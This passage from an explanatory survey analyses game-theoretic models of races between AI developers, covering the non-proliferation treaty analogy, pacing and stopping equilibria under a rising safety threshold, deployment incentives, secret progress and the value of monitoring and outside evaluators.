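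Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

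The negotiations support the comparison. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology, but many other states objected to a treaty that would permanently divide countries into those with the bomb and those without it. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these states could build a weapon within ten years. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968, after the addition of articles that protected and promoted peaceful nuclear cooperation.

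On this reading, the treaty is an example of the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers conceded technology because several states were close enough to having nuclear weapons to be a threat, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that when the United States ratified it, the country was not committed to assisting states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of assistance was essential to persuading the states that gave up the option. They also cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who finds that the prospect of assistance has persuaded some states to join. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on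 joining non-proliferation agreements.

The evidence on the effects of this sharing is mixed. Several studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the IAEA regime has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, concedes that the regime has failed to stop several countries from acquiring the bomb but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

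Shared knowledge also preserves the laggard's ability to race in the model, so assistance that brings a state closer to a weapon does not by itself contradict the theory. But the bargain holds only while the laggard prefers it. If the laggard's circumstances change, for instance because it comes to fear a neighbour, the technology it has received makes leaving the agreement more attractive.

Stafford and Trager note that nuclear weapons already existed when states negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas nobody in their model has transformative AI at the start. The treaty also covers many states, and allies' promises of military protection helped persuade some of them to forgo nuclear weapons. The United States and China fear each other, so such a promise between them would be hard to imagine.

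The most important difference is that the non-proliferation treaty asked the states behind the two superpowers to stay out of a race, while the superpowers continued to deploy more warheads for most of the Cold War. Their warhead numbers began to fall steadily only in the late 1980s, around the time they negotiated a separate arms reduction treaty. The non-proliferation treaty is therefore better evidence for an agreement between the leading AI powers and the countries well behind them than for one between the two front-runners.

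## Racing under a shared risk of disaster

Stafford and Trager's deal stops the laggard and lets the leader continue at full speed, so it is of little use to two front-runners who are almost level. Fudenberg and Koh study such a pair in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their firms sign no agreement and compete for no final prize. Only the risk of a disaster that would ruin both could make them slow down.

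### The model

Time is continuous, and at every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so a year at half speed adds as much as six months at full speed. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can start again at any time. Each firm sees the other's capability without delay, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

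A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. Its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time given that it has not happened yet, depends on how far above the threshold the frontier is. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger therefore lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them never crossed the threshold.

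Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and let one unit of time be ten years. A year of racing then raises a firm's profit by about 22 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. Each firm gives next year's profit about 74 per cent as much weight as this year's. Let the hazard above the threshold be constant at 0.3, 0.8 or 1.2, so that the chance of disaster there is about 3, 8 or 11 per cent a year.

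If both firms start on the threshold and pace, each advances at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α−β) = 0.5, and there is no danger. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r−x), so pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, or four years of profit at today's rate. If both race, profits grow at rate 1, but the hazard λ reduces the value of future profits as extra discounting would, so racing is worth 1/(2+λ).

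| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.263 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3125 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

If the firms had to fix their speeds forever, the game would be deadlock at a hazard of 0.3, a prisoner's dilemma at 0.8 and a stag hunt at 1.2. But each firm can change its speed at any moment, so the results depend on how the other firm would respond to a change.

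### Wait or run on

Fudenberg and Koh build their analysis on two simple pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, each firm's speed depends on where the two firms and the threshold are:

- Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race for ever.
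- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for itself, knowing that the other will race to catch up.

Suppose a leader is on the threshold with a lead of G. If it paces, the follower closes the gap at speed 1/2 and draws level after a time of 2G. Until then the leader's profit stays flat, because its own progress and the follower's cancel out. After that both pace. Waiting is therefore worth, per unit of the leader's current profit,

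(1 − e^(−6G))/3 + 0.4e^(−6G)

If the leader runs on at full speed instead, it keeps its lead, and the value is the same 1/(2+λ) as in joint racing.

If the leader is ahead by 0.1, the progress that a firm makes in one year of racing, waiting is worth 0.370 to it. At a hazard of 0.8, continuing to race is worth 0.357, so the leader gives up its lead and waits. If its lead were more than about 0.17, or 1.7 years of racing, it would keep racing forever. At a hazard of 1.2, it waits however large its lead is, because waiting is always worth more than 1/3 and continuing to race is worth only 0.3125.

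The follower has a reason to hurry in this equilibrium, because a wider gap makes waiting less attractive to the leader. If the hazard rises gradually with distance from the threshold, the leader's third option is to continue briefly while the danger is still small and then pause.

The pacing profile does not always lead to pacing. At a hazard of 0.8, level firms that start above the threshold pause only if safety will reach them within about a year. At 1.2, they are willing to wait almost two years. If safety is further behind, they would lose more in profits by waiting than they would gain from the reduced danger, so they race until disaster occurs.

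### Three regions

The main theorem uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. In the example, the effective hazard is λ.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing profile | Pacing for ever from a level start on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Impossible |
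| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium outcome |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium outcome |

Both cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the extra profit growth a firm gets by speeding up. Speeding up from g to 1 adds (1−g)α to the growth rate of the firm's profit. If the rival speeds up too, the gain falls to (1−g)(α−β). When the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), speeding up is worthwhile even if the rival follows at once. When it is above (1−g)α, speeding up is not worthwhile even if the rival never responds. Between the cutoffs, it is worthwhile only if the rival does not respond.

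At a hazard of 0.3, a firm does better by racing for ever than by pacing. Even if its rival responds with the harshest punishment available, which is to race as well, the firm gets 0.435 instead of the 0.4 it would get from pacing, so no threat can deter it. Both firms prefer the race, although it carries a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. People outside the two firms might view that risk very differently.

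At 0.8 the same deviation fails, because the rival responds at once and the deviator gets 0.357. Slowing down alone also fails if the other firm races regardless. A leader with a lead of 0.1 that paced until its rival drew level, and then raced again, would get 0.346, compared with 0.357 for racing from the start. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe a similar position.

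At 1.2, slowing down is worth 0.322 to the leader and racing only 0.3125, so the racing profile is not subgame perfect. However, joint racing from a level start never reaches this situation. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other takes over the frontier and the danger stays the same, so the slower firm only loses profit. Joint racing from a level start is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on the belief that a firm with a lead would go on racing, which is false for a leader on the threshold.

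Faster safety work makes racing harder to sustain. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing becomes an equilibrium outcome once g reaches 0.7, and the racing profile stops being an equilibrium when g passes 0.85. Faster safety work helps less if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, because it also makes a racing firm move away from the threshold more slowly and spend longer at a low hazard. With the example's other numbers, the racing profile remains an equilibrium at every g if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

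Patience matters much less here than in the yearly game, where restraint under the grim trigger required a δ of at least 0.5. With a constant hazard, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. In the yearly game, a developer that breaches races alone for a year before the other can react. In this model the other reacts immediately, so there is no temporary gain to weigh against later losses. Patience helps only if the hazard rises, because the worst danger then comes late in the race.

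### All subgame-perfect equilibria

The two profiles are Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state. Fudenberg and Koh also ask what firms could achieve if their plans depended on the whole history.

Permanent pacing can be sustained by a grim trigger, under which both firms pace along the threshold and race forever after either one departs. A firm that departs can get at most the value of joint racing from that moment, so the trigger deters departure if and only if pacing is worth at least as much. In the example, this requires a hazard of at least 0.5, the same condition as for the pacing profile. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed (1−g)α, because above that level a leader might not carry out the threat to race. At a hazard of 1.2, the firms do not need the threat, because racing against a rival that keeps pacing is worth only 0.370.

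The grim trigger result also holds for many other profit functions, but only if each firm prefers pacing to racing at every later point on the path. If progress became so much more profitable at some future level of capability that one firm would then prefer to race, permanent pacing could not be an equilibrium outcome today.

#### When racing is the only outcome

Below the lower cutoff, each firm can guarantee itself the value of joint racing, so any subgame-perfect equilibrium must give the two firms at least twice that value in total. If every other outcome gives a smaller total, joint racing is the only possible equilibrium outcome. However, profits grow exponentially, and the firms' combined profits can be higher when only one races than when both do. At a hazard of 0.3, combined profits are 1.002 when one firm races and 0.870 when both do.

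The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on discounting:

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

The right-hand side is the point where the two totals are equal, which is 5 in the example. The condition fails with r = 3 and λ = 0.3. It holds with r = 5, because the unequal total is then 0.462 and the equal total is 0.465. Permanent pacing is still impossible at r = 3, but the theorem does not determine whether the firms could agree on some pattern of unequal progress.

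#### An outcome better than pacing

Between the cutoffs, the firms can sometimes do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races while the other waits, and then they swap. With a constant hazard, this requires r + λ to be smaller than α, so that a racing firm's expected discounted profit grows during its turn. The example fails this condition at r = 3 but meets it at r = 1.1 and a hazard of 0.8, where taking turns is worth more than 10 to each firm, compared with about 1.7 for pacing. If either firm departs from the schedule, both race forever.

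This outcome benefits the firms but harms everyone else. On the scale used here, the first turn lasts at least ten years, and each later turn is more than twice as long as the one before. The racing firm ends each turn above the safety threshold, so a disaster eventually happens. The size of the firms' gain also shows how much the model rewards a temporary lead when profits grow exponentially without limit.

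#### How likely disaster can be

The last general result limits the probability of disaster in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with the firms level on the threshold. If one firm pauses, its rival is alone at the frontier. A disaster would ruin the rival too, so the rival has its own reason to let safety catch up, and the firm that paused benefits from that caution. Pausing can therefore guarantee a firm more than joint racing would, and this higher guarantee strengthens the same argument at an earlier date. Repeating the step gives a minimum payoff that every equilibrium must provide, which rules out paths with too much danger.

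The result requires r > α and g > 1/2. The second condition ensures that the rival can reach the threshold and pace safely for a while before the firm that paused, now racing again, catches up.

The example has g = 1/2 and just misses the second condition. A slightly larger g would not help much. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, the guarantee never exceeds the value of joint racing at any of the three hazards, so the limit on danger is no lower than the danger of joint racing.

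The limit is useful when the danger is large compared with the gains from progress. Suppose that α = 0.2, β = 0.1, r = 3, g = 0.9 and the hazard is 3. Each firm then gets at least about 0.25 in every equilibrium but only 0.17 from joint racing, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium has both firms racing for ever. The chance of disaster within two years can still be as high as 37 per cent in equilibrium, compared with 45 per cent under joint racing and zero under pacing.

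### How much depends on the assumptions

#### Two identical firms

In the models that treat the race as a single decision, more firms usually mean more danger. Suppose a third firm joins the race here, and each firm's profit falls at rate β with the progress of each of its two rivals. When all three race, profits do not grow, since α − 2β = 0, so any hazard makes joint pacing better than joint racing. But a leader facing two racing rivals still gains (1−g)α from keeping its speed. The range in which both outcomes are possible would therefore widen from 0.5–1 to 0–1, and more would depend on what the firms expect of one another.

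Differences between firms are a bigger problem, because each firm must prefer pacing to racing. Suppose that the second firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 3 instead of 2. At a hazard of 0.8, pacing is worth 0.5 to that firm and joint racing is worth 0.556, so it races. The first firm still prefers pacing but cannot stop it. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where several players decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against each other. In any equilibrium without randomization, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels they can sustain.

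#### Safety from outside

Neither firm in the model can speed up safety work. If firms could pay to do so, they would probably spend too little, because both benefit whichever one pays. For example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.4 to 0.417 for both firms.

In the game, the threshold also keeps rising during a pause. If researchers can study some dangers only on the most capable models, the threshold would rise more slowly during a pause and waiting would be worth less. Both firms in the game also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race against one that believes it is 0.8.

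#### Only profits at stake

A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. A modest fine could be enough. At a hazard of 0.3, joint pacing would become better than joint racing if a disaster also cost each firm a fine of more than about 2.7 years of its profit at the time. But a court would have to be able to collect the fine after the disaster.

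#### Profits and paths

With exponential profits, each additional unit of capability raises profit by the same percentage. No lead is decisive, because a follower earns less than the leader but stays in business and can always catch up if the leader lets it. This assumption fits companies that sell similar products better than states that expect the winner to dominate the loser.

Continuous time also creates a technical difficulty. If both firms follow the rule "race, except pace when exactly on the threshold," the rule is consistent with both staying on the threshold and passing it, because what the firms do at a single instant does not change their capability. Fudenberg and Koh value each pair of strategies by the best path consistent with it, which favours pacing whenever the strategies allow an accidental departure.

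Finally, the firms see each other's progress immediately. If a firm can develop a model privately for some time before releasing it, pacing becomes harder to sustain.

### Choices that nobody can take back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can pause and then race again later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only permanently. In that model, the danger comes from development itself and ends once both firms have stopped.

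If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier in every subgame-perfect equilibrium advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at its current level. At that upper point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on. The argument extends to more than two firms.

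In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market that grows with their technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises at a rate of 0.4. In every equilibrium, the frontier stops advancing after 1.9 to 3.5 units of time.

The possibility of restarting can make restraint easier. If stopping is permanent, with α = 2 and a constant hazard of 0.8, a firm would continue even after its rival had stopped, so neither firm ever stops. Stopping for good gives up all the growth from a firm's own progress, a rate of 2, while pacing behind a moving safety threshold gives up only half of that growth.

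#### The suicide region

Deployment may be harder to reverse than a pause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the game ends when the first player deploys AGI. Deployment costs that player I. With probability π the AGI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other player receives a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

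second: SπV − (1−π)D

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so being first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1−2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π). In the range between these two values, which the paper calls the suicide region, a player deploys even though it expects a loss.

With π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0, the first threshold is 12.5 and the second is 37.5. At V = 30, the player that deploys expects −6 and the other expects −20, so each wants to deploy first. If D were 1,000, the second threshold would rise to 262.5 and the first would stay at 12.5. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the region between the thresholds but does not make either player more careful. With D = 100, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 62.5.

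A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it rates its own AGI as 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's as 70 per cent. By its own estimate, deploying first reduces its expected losses by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it prefers to go first at any positive V. The paper calls this the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the players most afraid of disaster can be the quickest to deploy. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited accident, would do little to slow the race and may even speed it up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.8 rather than 0.3 would make pacing possible.

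Much of this difference comes from what a player compares deployment with. The suicide-region calculation compares going first with going second and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. In that case, each player would get 0 at V = 30, which is better than −6. The paper justifies the omission by treating the rival's acceleration as given, because the race it models is already under way, whereas the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is about whether countries should start to race.

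A better argument for the suicide region resembles the unravelling of a race with a known final year. Suppose both players expect V to rise well above 37.5. One of them would eventually deploy at a profit, and the other, expecting this, would rather deploy just before. Repeating this reasoning moves deployment earlier, until it happens when V is only 12.5. But the size of the catastrophe still matters. If D is 1,000 and nobody expects V ever to reach 262.5, the argument has no starting point, and mutual waiting can be an equilibrium. The paper derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so it does not solve for when players deploy.

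The paper proposes two remedies. One is a private liability, which only the player that deploys has to pay, so it does not cancel. The liability must be 2D, or 200 in the example, to raise the first threshold to the planner's 62.5. The paper accepts that nobody could post such a sum against the end of the world and recommends the liability mainly for disasters that people would survive. The formula does not quite match the proposal. In the formula, the player pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but in the proposal it loses a deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

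The other remedy is to share the prize. With S = 0.4, the first threshold also rises to 62.5. With an equal split, nobody gains by being first, whatever the value of V.

The paper also considers inspections. If they show that the rival is still far from being able to deploy, a leader can wait until deployment would be worthwhile even without a rival. Near the end of the race, inspections can have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize for whoever comes second.

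## Hidden progress and late detection

A developer can retaliate only after learning of a breach. In the running example, each developer learns at the end of the year what the other did, and in the models of pacing and stopping, the firms usually see each other's moves immediately. Real developers train models in private and may use them internally before outsiders learn how capable they are.

### Racing unseen for several years

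Suppose racing stays hidden for d years. A developer could also notice a breach from its own payoff, which drops from 3 to 0, so suppose payoff figures arrive with the same delay. If both follow the grim trigger and A races in secret, A gains 2 in each hidden year and loses 2 in every year after that. The threat deters A only if

δᵈ ≥ 1/2

The threshold for δ is the usual 0.5 when the detection delay d is one year. It rises to 0.71 for a delay of two years, 0.79 for three and 0.84 for four. At δ = 0.9, restraint can be sustained with a delay of six years but not seven.

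If the race has an unknown end and the final prize is left out, a 10 per cent yearly chance of ending gives δ = 0.855, and restraint can be sustained with a detection delay of up to four years. The longest delay falls to two years at a 20 per cent chance (δ = 0.76) and one year at 30 per cent (δ = 0.665).

A final prize W shortens these delays, because each hidden year may turn out to be the last. If the race ends each year with probability h and a lone racer then wins 90 per cent of the time, a hidden year gains A 2 + 0.4hW. The largest prize compatible with restraint is:

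| Yearly chance that the race ends | Noticed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 245 | 86 | 33 | 7 |
| 20% | 54 | 9 | None | None |
| 30% | 16 | None | None | None |

Detection can also be random. If inspectors catch a racer with probability q each year, restraint holds when q ≥ (1−δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9 this threshold is about 11 per cent, which means inspectors take nine years on average to catch a racer. This deters racing as well as a fixed detection delay of between six and seven years, because inspectors may catch the racer in the first year and a developer that discounts the future gives early punishment the most weight.

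False alarms are expensive under the grim trigger. If inspectors also wrongly report a restrained developer with probability f each year, and both sides act on every report, the requirement becomes

q ≥ (1−δ)/δ + 2f

With f = 5 per cent and δ = 0.9, inspectors must catch at least 21 per cent of racers a year to sustain restraint. Even then, restraint is worth only about 23.8 to each developer instead of 30, because a false report eventually ends it.

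### Equilibrium when players cannot see everything

Secrecy also makes subgame perfection less effective at ruling out empty threats. If recent racing is always hidden, the players never share knowledge of the full history, so no new subgame begins after the start of the game. Every Nash equilibrium is then subgame-perfect, including those that rest on such threats.

In a variant of the embargo game, A can hold back and keep its laboratories open to visitors, which gives each side a payoff of 3. A can also close them, and then B cannot tell whether A is racing inside.

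| | B accepts | B imposes an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes its laboratories and races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A closes its laboratories and holds back** | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |

A keeps its laboratories open, and B threatens an embargo if they close. This is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect because no subgame begins at B's decision, even though B would be worse off imposing the embargo in either row.

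A perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this threat by adding beliefs to the strategies. Wherever a player has to choose, it assigns probabilities to what may have happened. Its strategy from then on must be a best response given those probabilities, which must follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, wherever the rule applies. Accepting is better for B whatever it believes, so the embargo threat is not credible. A closes its laboratories and races, and B, knowing A's strategy, is certain that A is racing.

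Beliefs usually matter more than this. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a secret programme, and inspections would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year. After a year without a discovery, B's estimate falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent, and after two years to about 6 per cent.

Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after an event that has probability zero under the strategies. The modeller can then choose the beliefs, and an equilibrium may depend on implausible ones.

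### How long a lag pacing can survive

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. A firm deploys each new level of capability a fixed time L after reaching it internally. Until then, the rival firm can't see the new capability, which brings neither profit nor danger.

The lag L helps a secret racer in two ways. The rival does not notice the racing until the faster models come out, and when it speeds up in response, its own faster models take another L to reach the market. The racer therefore has the market advantage to itself for a time L and keeps a lead of (1−g)L afterwards, where g is the speed of safety work.

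Take the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and a constant hazard of 0.8 above the threshold. While the rival's deployed models still advance at the pacing speed, the racer's profit grows at rate 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce its value at rate 3.8, for a net rate of 2.3. Once the rival's faster models arrive, profit grows at rate 1, and the net rate is 2.8. Counted from the moment the first faster model comes out, racing is worth

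B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8

With no lag, B(L) is 0.357, the value of joint racing. It rises towards 0.435 as the lag grows, reaching 0.4, the value of pacing, at L ≈ 0.35. Fudenberg and Koh call this critical lag L*. Joint pacing can be an equilibrium outcome when the lag is shorter than L* but not when it is longer.

On the scale used earlier, where one unit of time is ten years, the critical lag is three and a half years. But the unit is arbitrary. If it were one year, the same numbers would give about four months, so the model does not estimate how much secrecy real developers could tolerate. It does show how strongly the answer depends on the hazard:

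| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at every lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing holds at every lag |

The lag does not change the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Joint racing is an equilibrium outcome at every lag and every hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh use Nash equilibrium here, which strengthens their negative result. No Nash equilibrium supports pacing at a low hazard, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium does either. The punishment that supports pacing between the two cutoffs is still credible. After a detected breach, giving up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of a firm's profit by 2 but reduces accumulated hazard by at most 0.8/(1−g) = 1.6. Racing is therefore the best reply whatever the firm believes its rival is hiding.

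The assumption that undeployed models are harmless makes secret racing more attractive. Suppose instead that the firms keep their internal models at the safety threshold and any internal model above it is immediately dangerous. A secret racer then bears the hazard for a lag L before it earns anything extra. At a hazard of 0.8, racing permanently would be worth less than pacing, however long the lag. This is a reason to find out how much danger comes from internal use, as well as how long companies keep their models private.

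### Deals that hold without inspection

Stafford and Trager reach a more hopeful result for the agreement in which a leading state shares older technology and the laggard does no research. They solve the model numerically, with only one side at a time unable to see the other's progress.

When the laggard can do research in secret, cheating looks attractive because it may reach transformative AI (TAI) first, and the leader's gifts stop it from falling further behind than it was at the start if the research goes badly. But the laggard cannot fully use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident during testing would expose the cheating and end the deal.

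For some parameter values, the leader expects the laggard to cheat and so refuses to share. For others, the deal holds even though the leader cannot inspect anything, for instance when TAI is probably many years away or when accidents are likely or severe. The laggard receives the leader's older discoveries for free, while doing its own research would add costs now for a distant chance of winning. Stafford and Trager note that some laggards would not cheat even if they had no chance of being caught.

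When the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, it can't demand a unit of knowledge for each one. The contract instead requires the leader to hand over one unit every K years. If the leader misses a date, both states go back to racing.

Such a deal can collapse through bad luck. The gap between the states shrinks if the leader makes few discoveries, and the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing left to share from one that is cheating. The deal is still an equilibrium when discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to bring TAI.

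In both extensions, each side can still see what the other does, so neither extension shows that two states could trust each other without being able to check. Stafford and Trager expect that states will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating. They think this may be feasible, since a large secret programme has to hire people and buy equipment. Small-scale cheating may even help bring about an agreement, because a laggard that can get away with a little of it has more reason to sign.

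### When a stop goes unnoticed

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* have the opposite problem. Stopping is permanent, and a firm that stops wants its rival to know, so that the rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. Until then, the stopped firm loses ground in the market and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. The rival learns little from silence, since a firm that has stopped looks the same as one that is still racing until the news arrives. Bayes' rule determines most beliefs in this perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It leaves open only the belief about exactly when a rival stopped if nobody expected it to stop.

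In their exponential example, monitoring rules out a permanent race only if reports arrive at a rate above rα/(λ−α+β) per unit of time, where λ is the hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3 as before, and a hazard of 2.5, this rate is 4, so news must take less than a quarter of a unit on average to arrive. (Below a hazard of 2, neither firm would ever stop.) If news is slower, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, but there are also others in which they stop. If it is faster, both firms stop in every equilibrium.

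The delay can be much longer when players are patient. In Fudenberg and Koh's calibration, with a discount rate of 0.1, an average delay of almost 15 units of time is short enough, even though racing leads to disaster after one unit on average. A safe market is worth 10 and a permanent race only about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival hears in time justifies stopping.

Even with fast monitoring, each firm would rather stop second, because it can earn extra profit by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. This profit is smaller when the detection delay is shorter, while both firms lose value at a steady rate as long as neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier therefore overshoots its limit under perfect monitoring by an amount at most of the order of the average delay.

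#### Faster news can make things worse

Doubts about the rival's rationality change this picture. Suppose each firm may be of a type that never stops, and each puts the odds that the other is rational at 0.09 to 1, a chance of about 8 per cent. In the same calibration, the outcome depends on how long news takes:

| Average delay before news of a stop | Equilibria at odds of 0.09 to 1 |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Rational firms may both stop at once, or race for ever |
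| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Both race for ever in every equilibrium |
| Less than about 0.6 units | One firm may stop first and a rational rival follow when it hears, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever has an upper limit below 1 |

An agreement to stop together at a set time is vulnerable to a firm that keeps racing until it learns that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for it is unattractive. Somewhat faster news makes waiting attractive enough to destroy the agreement, but stopping first in the hope that the rival follows becomes worthwhile only when news is much faster. Even instant news does not remove the danger, because the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever is still about 30 per cent at these odds. The odds are extremely pessimistic, and the exact delays depend on them, but the example is a reason not to assume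 that every improvement in monitoring helps.

### Knowing who is ahead

Monitoring can reveal how far a rival has got as well as whether it is keeping a promise, and the two kinds of information have different effects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the first kind. It extends the model of *Racing to the Precipice*, again drawing capabilities at random between 0 and μ, but a better performance (capability minus safety) no longer guarantees victory. The advantage it gives depends on the race's decisiveness, which ranges from 0, where luck determines the winner, upwards without limit. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose performance is 0.1 better wins about 65 per cent of the time.

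The model has three cases, in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to their owner, or public. The race is never more dangerous when capabilities are unknown to everyone than when each state knows only its own. A state that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners will help, and one that learns it is weak takes more risk to compensate.

Publishing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, but it leads states that turn out to be close to cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, which means that a loser values its rival's safe success at 0.1, compared with 1 for its own. In this case, public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that.

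The spread of capabilities matters too. In a fully decisive race, each state chooses safety of μ/(2 × 0.9) if it knows nothing. If it knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/1.9, and if both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by 0.9. In each case safety is capped at 1. The chance of disaster is then:

| Spread of capabilities (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
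| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities vary widely, a state that knows only its own high capability can be careful, and two weak states seldom race each other. Close races between two strong states are more common, and public information makes them dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims. The US Air Force believed them, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public proof that the rivals were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme set off no race with its rivals. The cases are more illustration than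 evidence, because there is only one for each situation and the researchers already had the theory when they chose them. The missile case is also about the size of an arsenal, while the model is about accidents with a new technology.

Stafford and Trager point to a further limit of models in which states choose only once. Information about a rival can change how hard these states compete, but they cannot use it to punish a breach. In a race that continues, a state that knows nothing of its rival's conduct cannot make its own restraint depend on it. Stafford and Trager also argue that openness is most harmful when everyone knows exactly what it takes to win, which is not true of transformative AI so far.

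### What outside evaluators could change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from letting an independent evaluator follow its internal research and report on progress before deployment. Their example is METR, which tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access would be a step in this direction.

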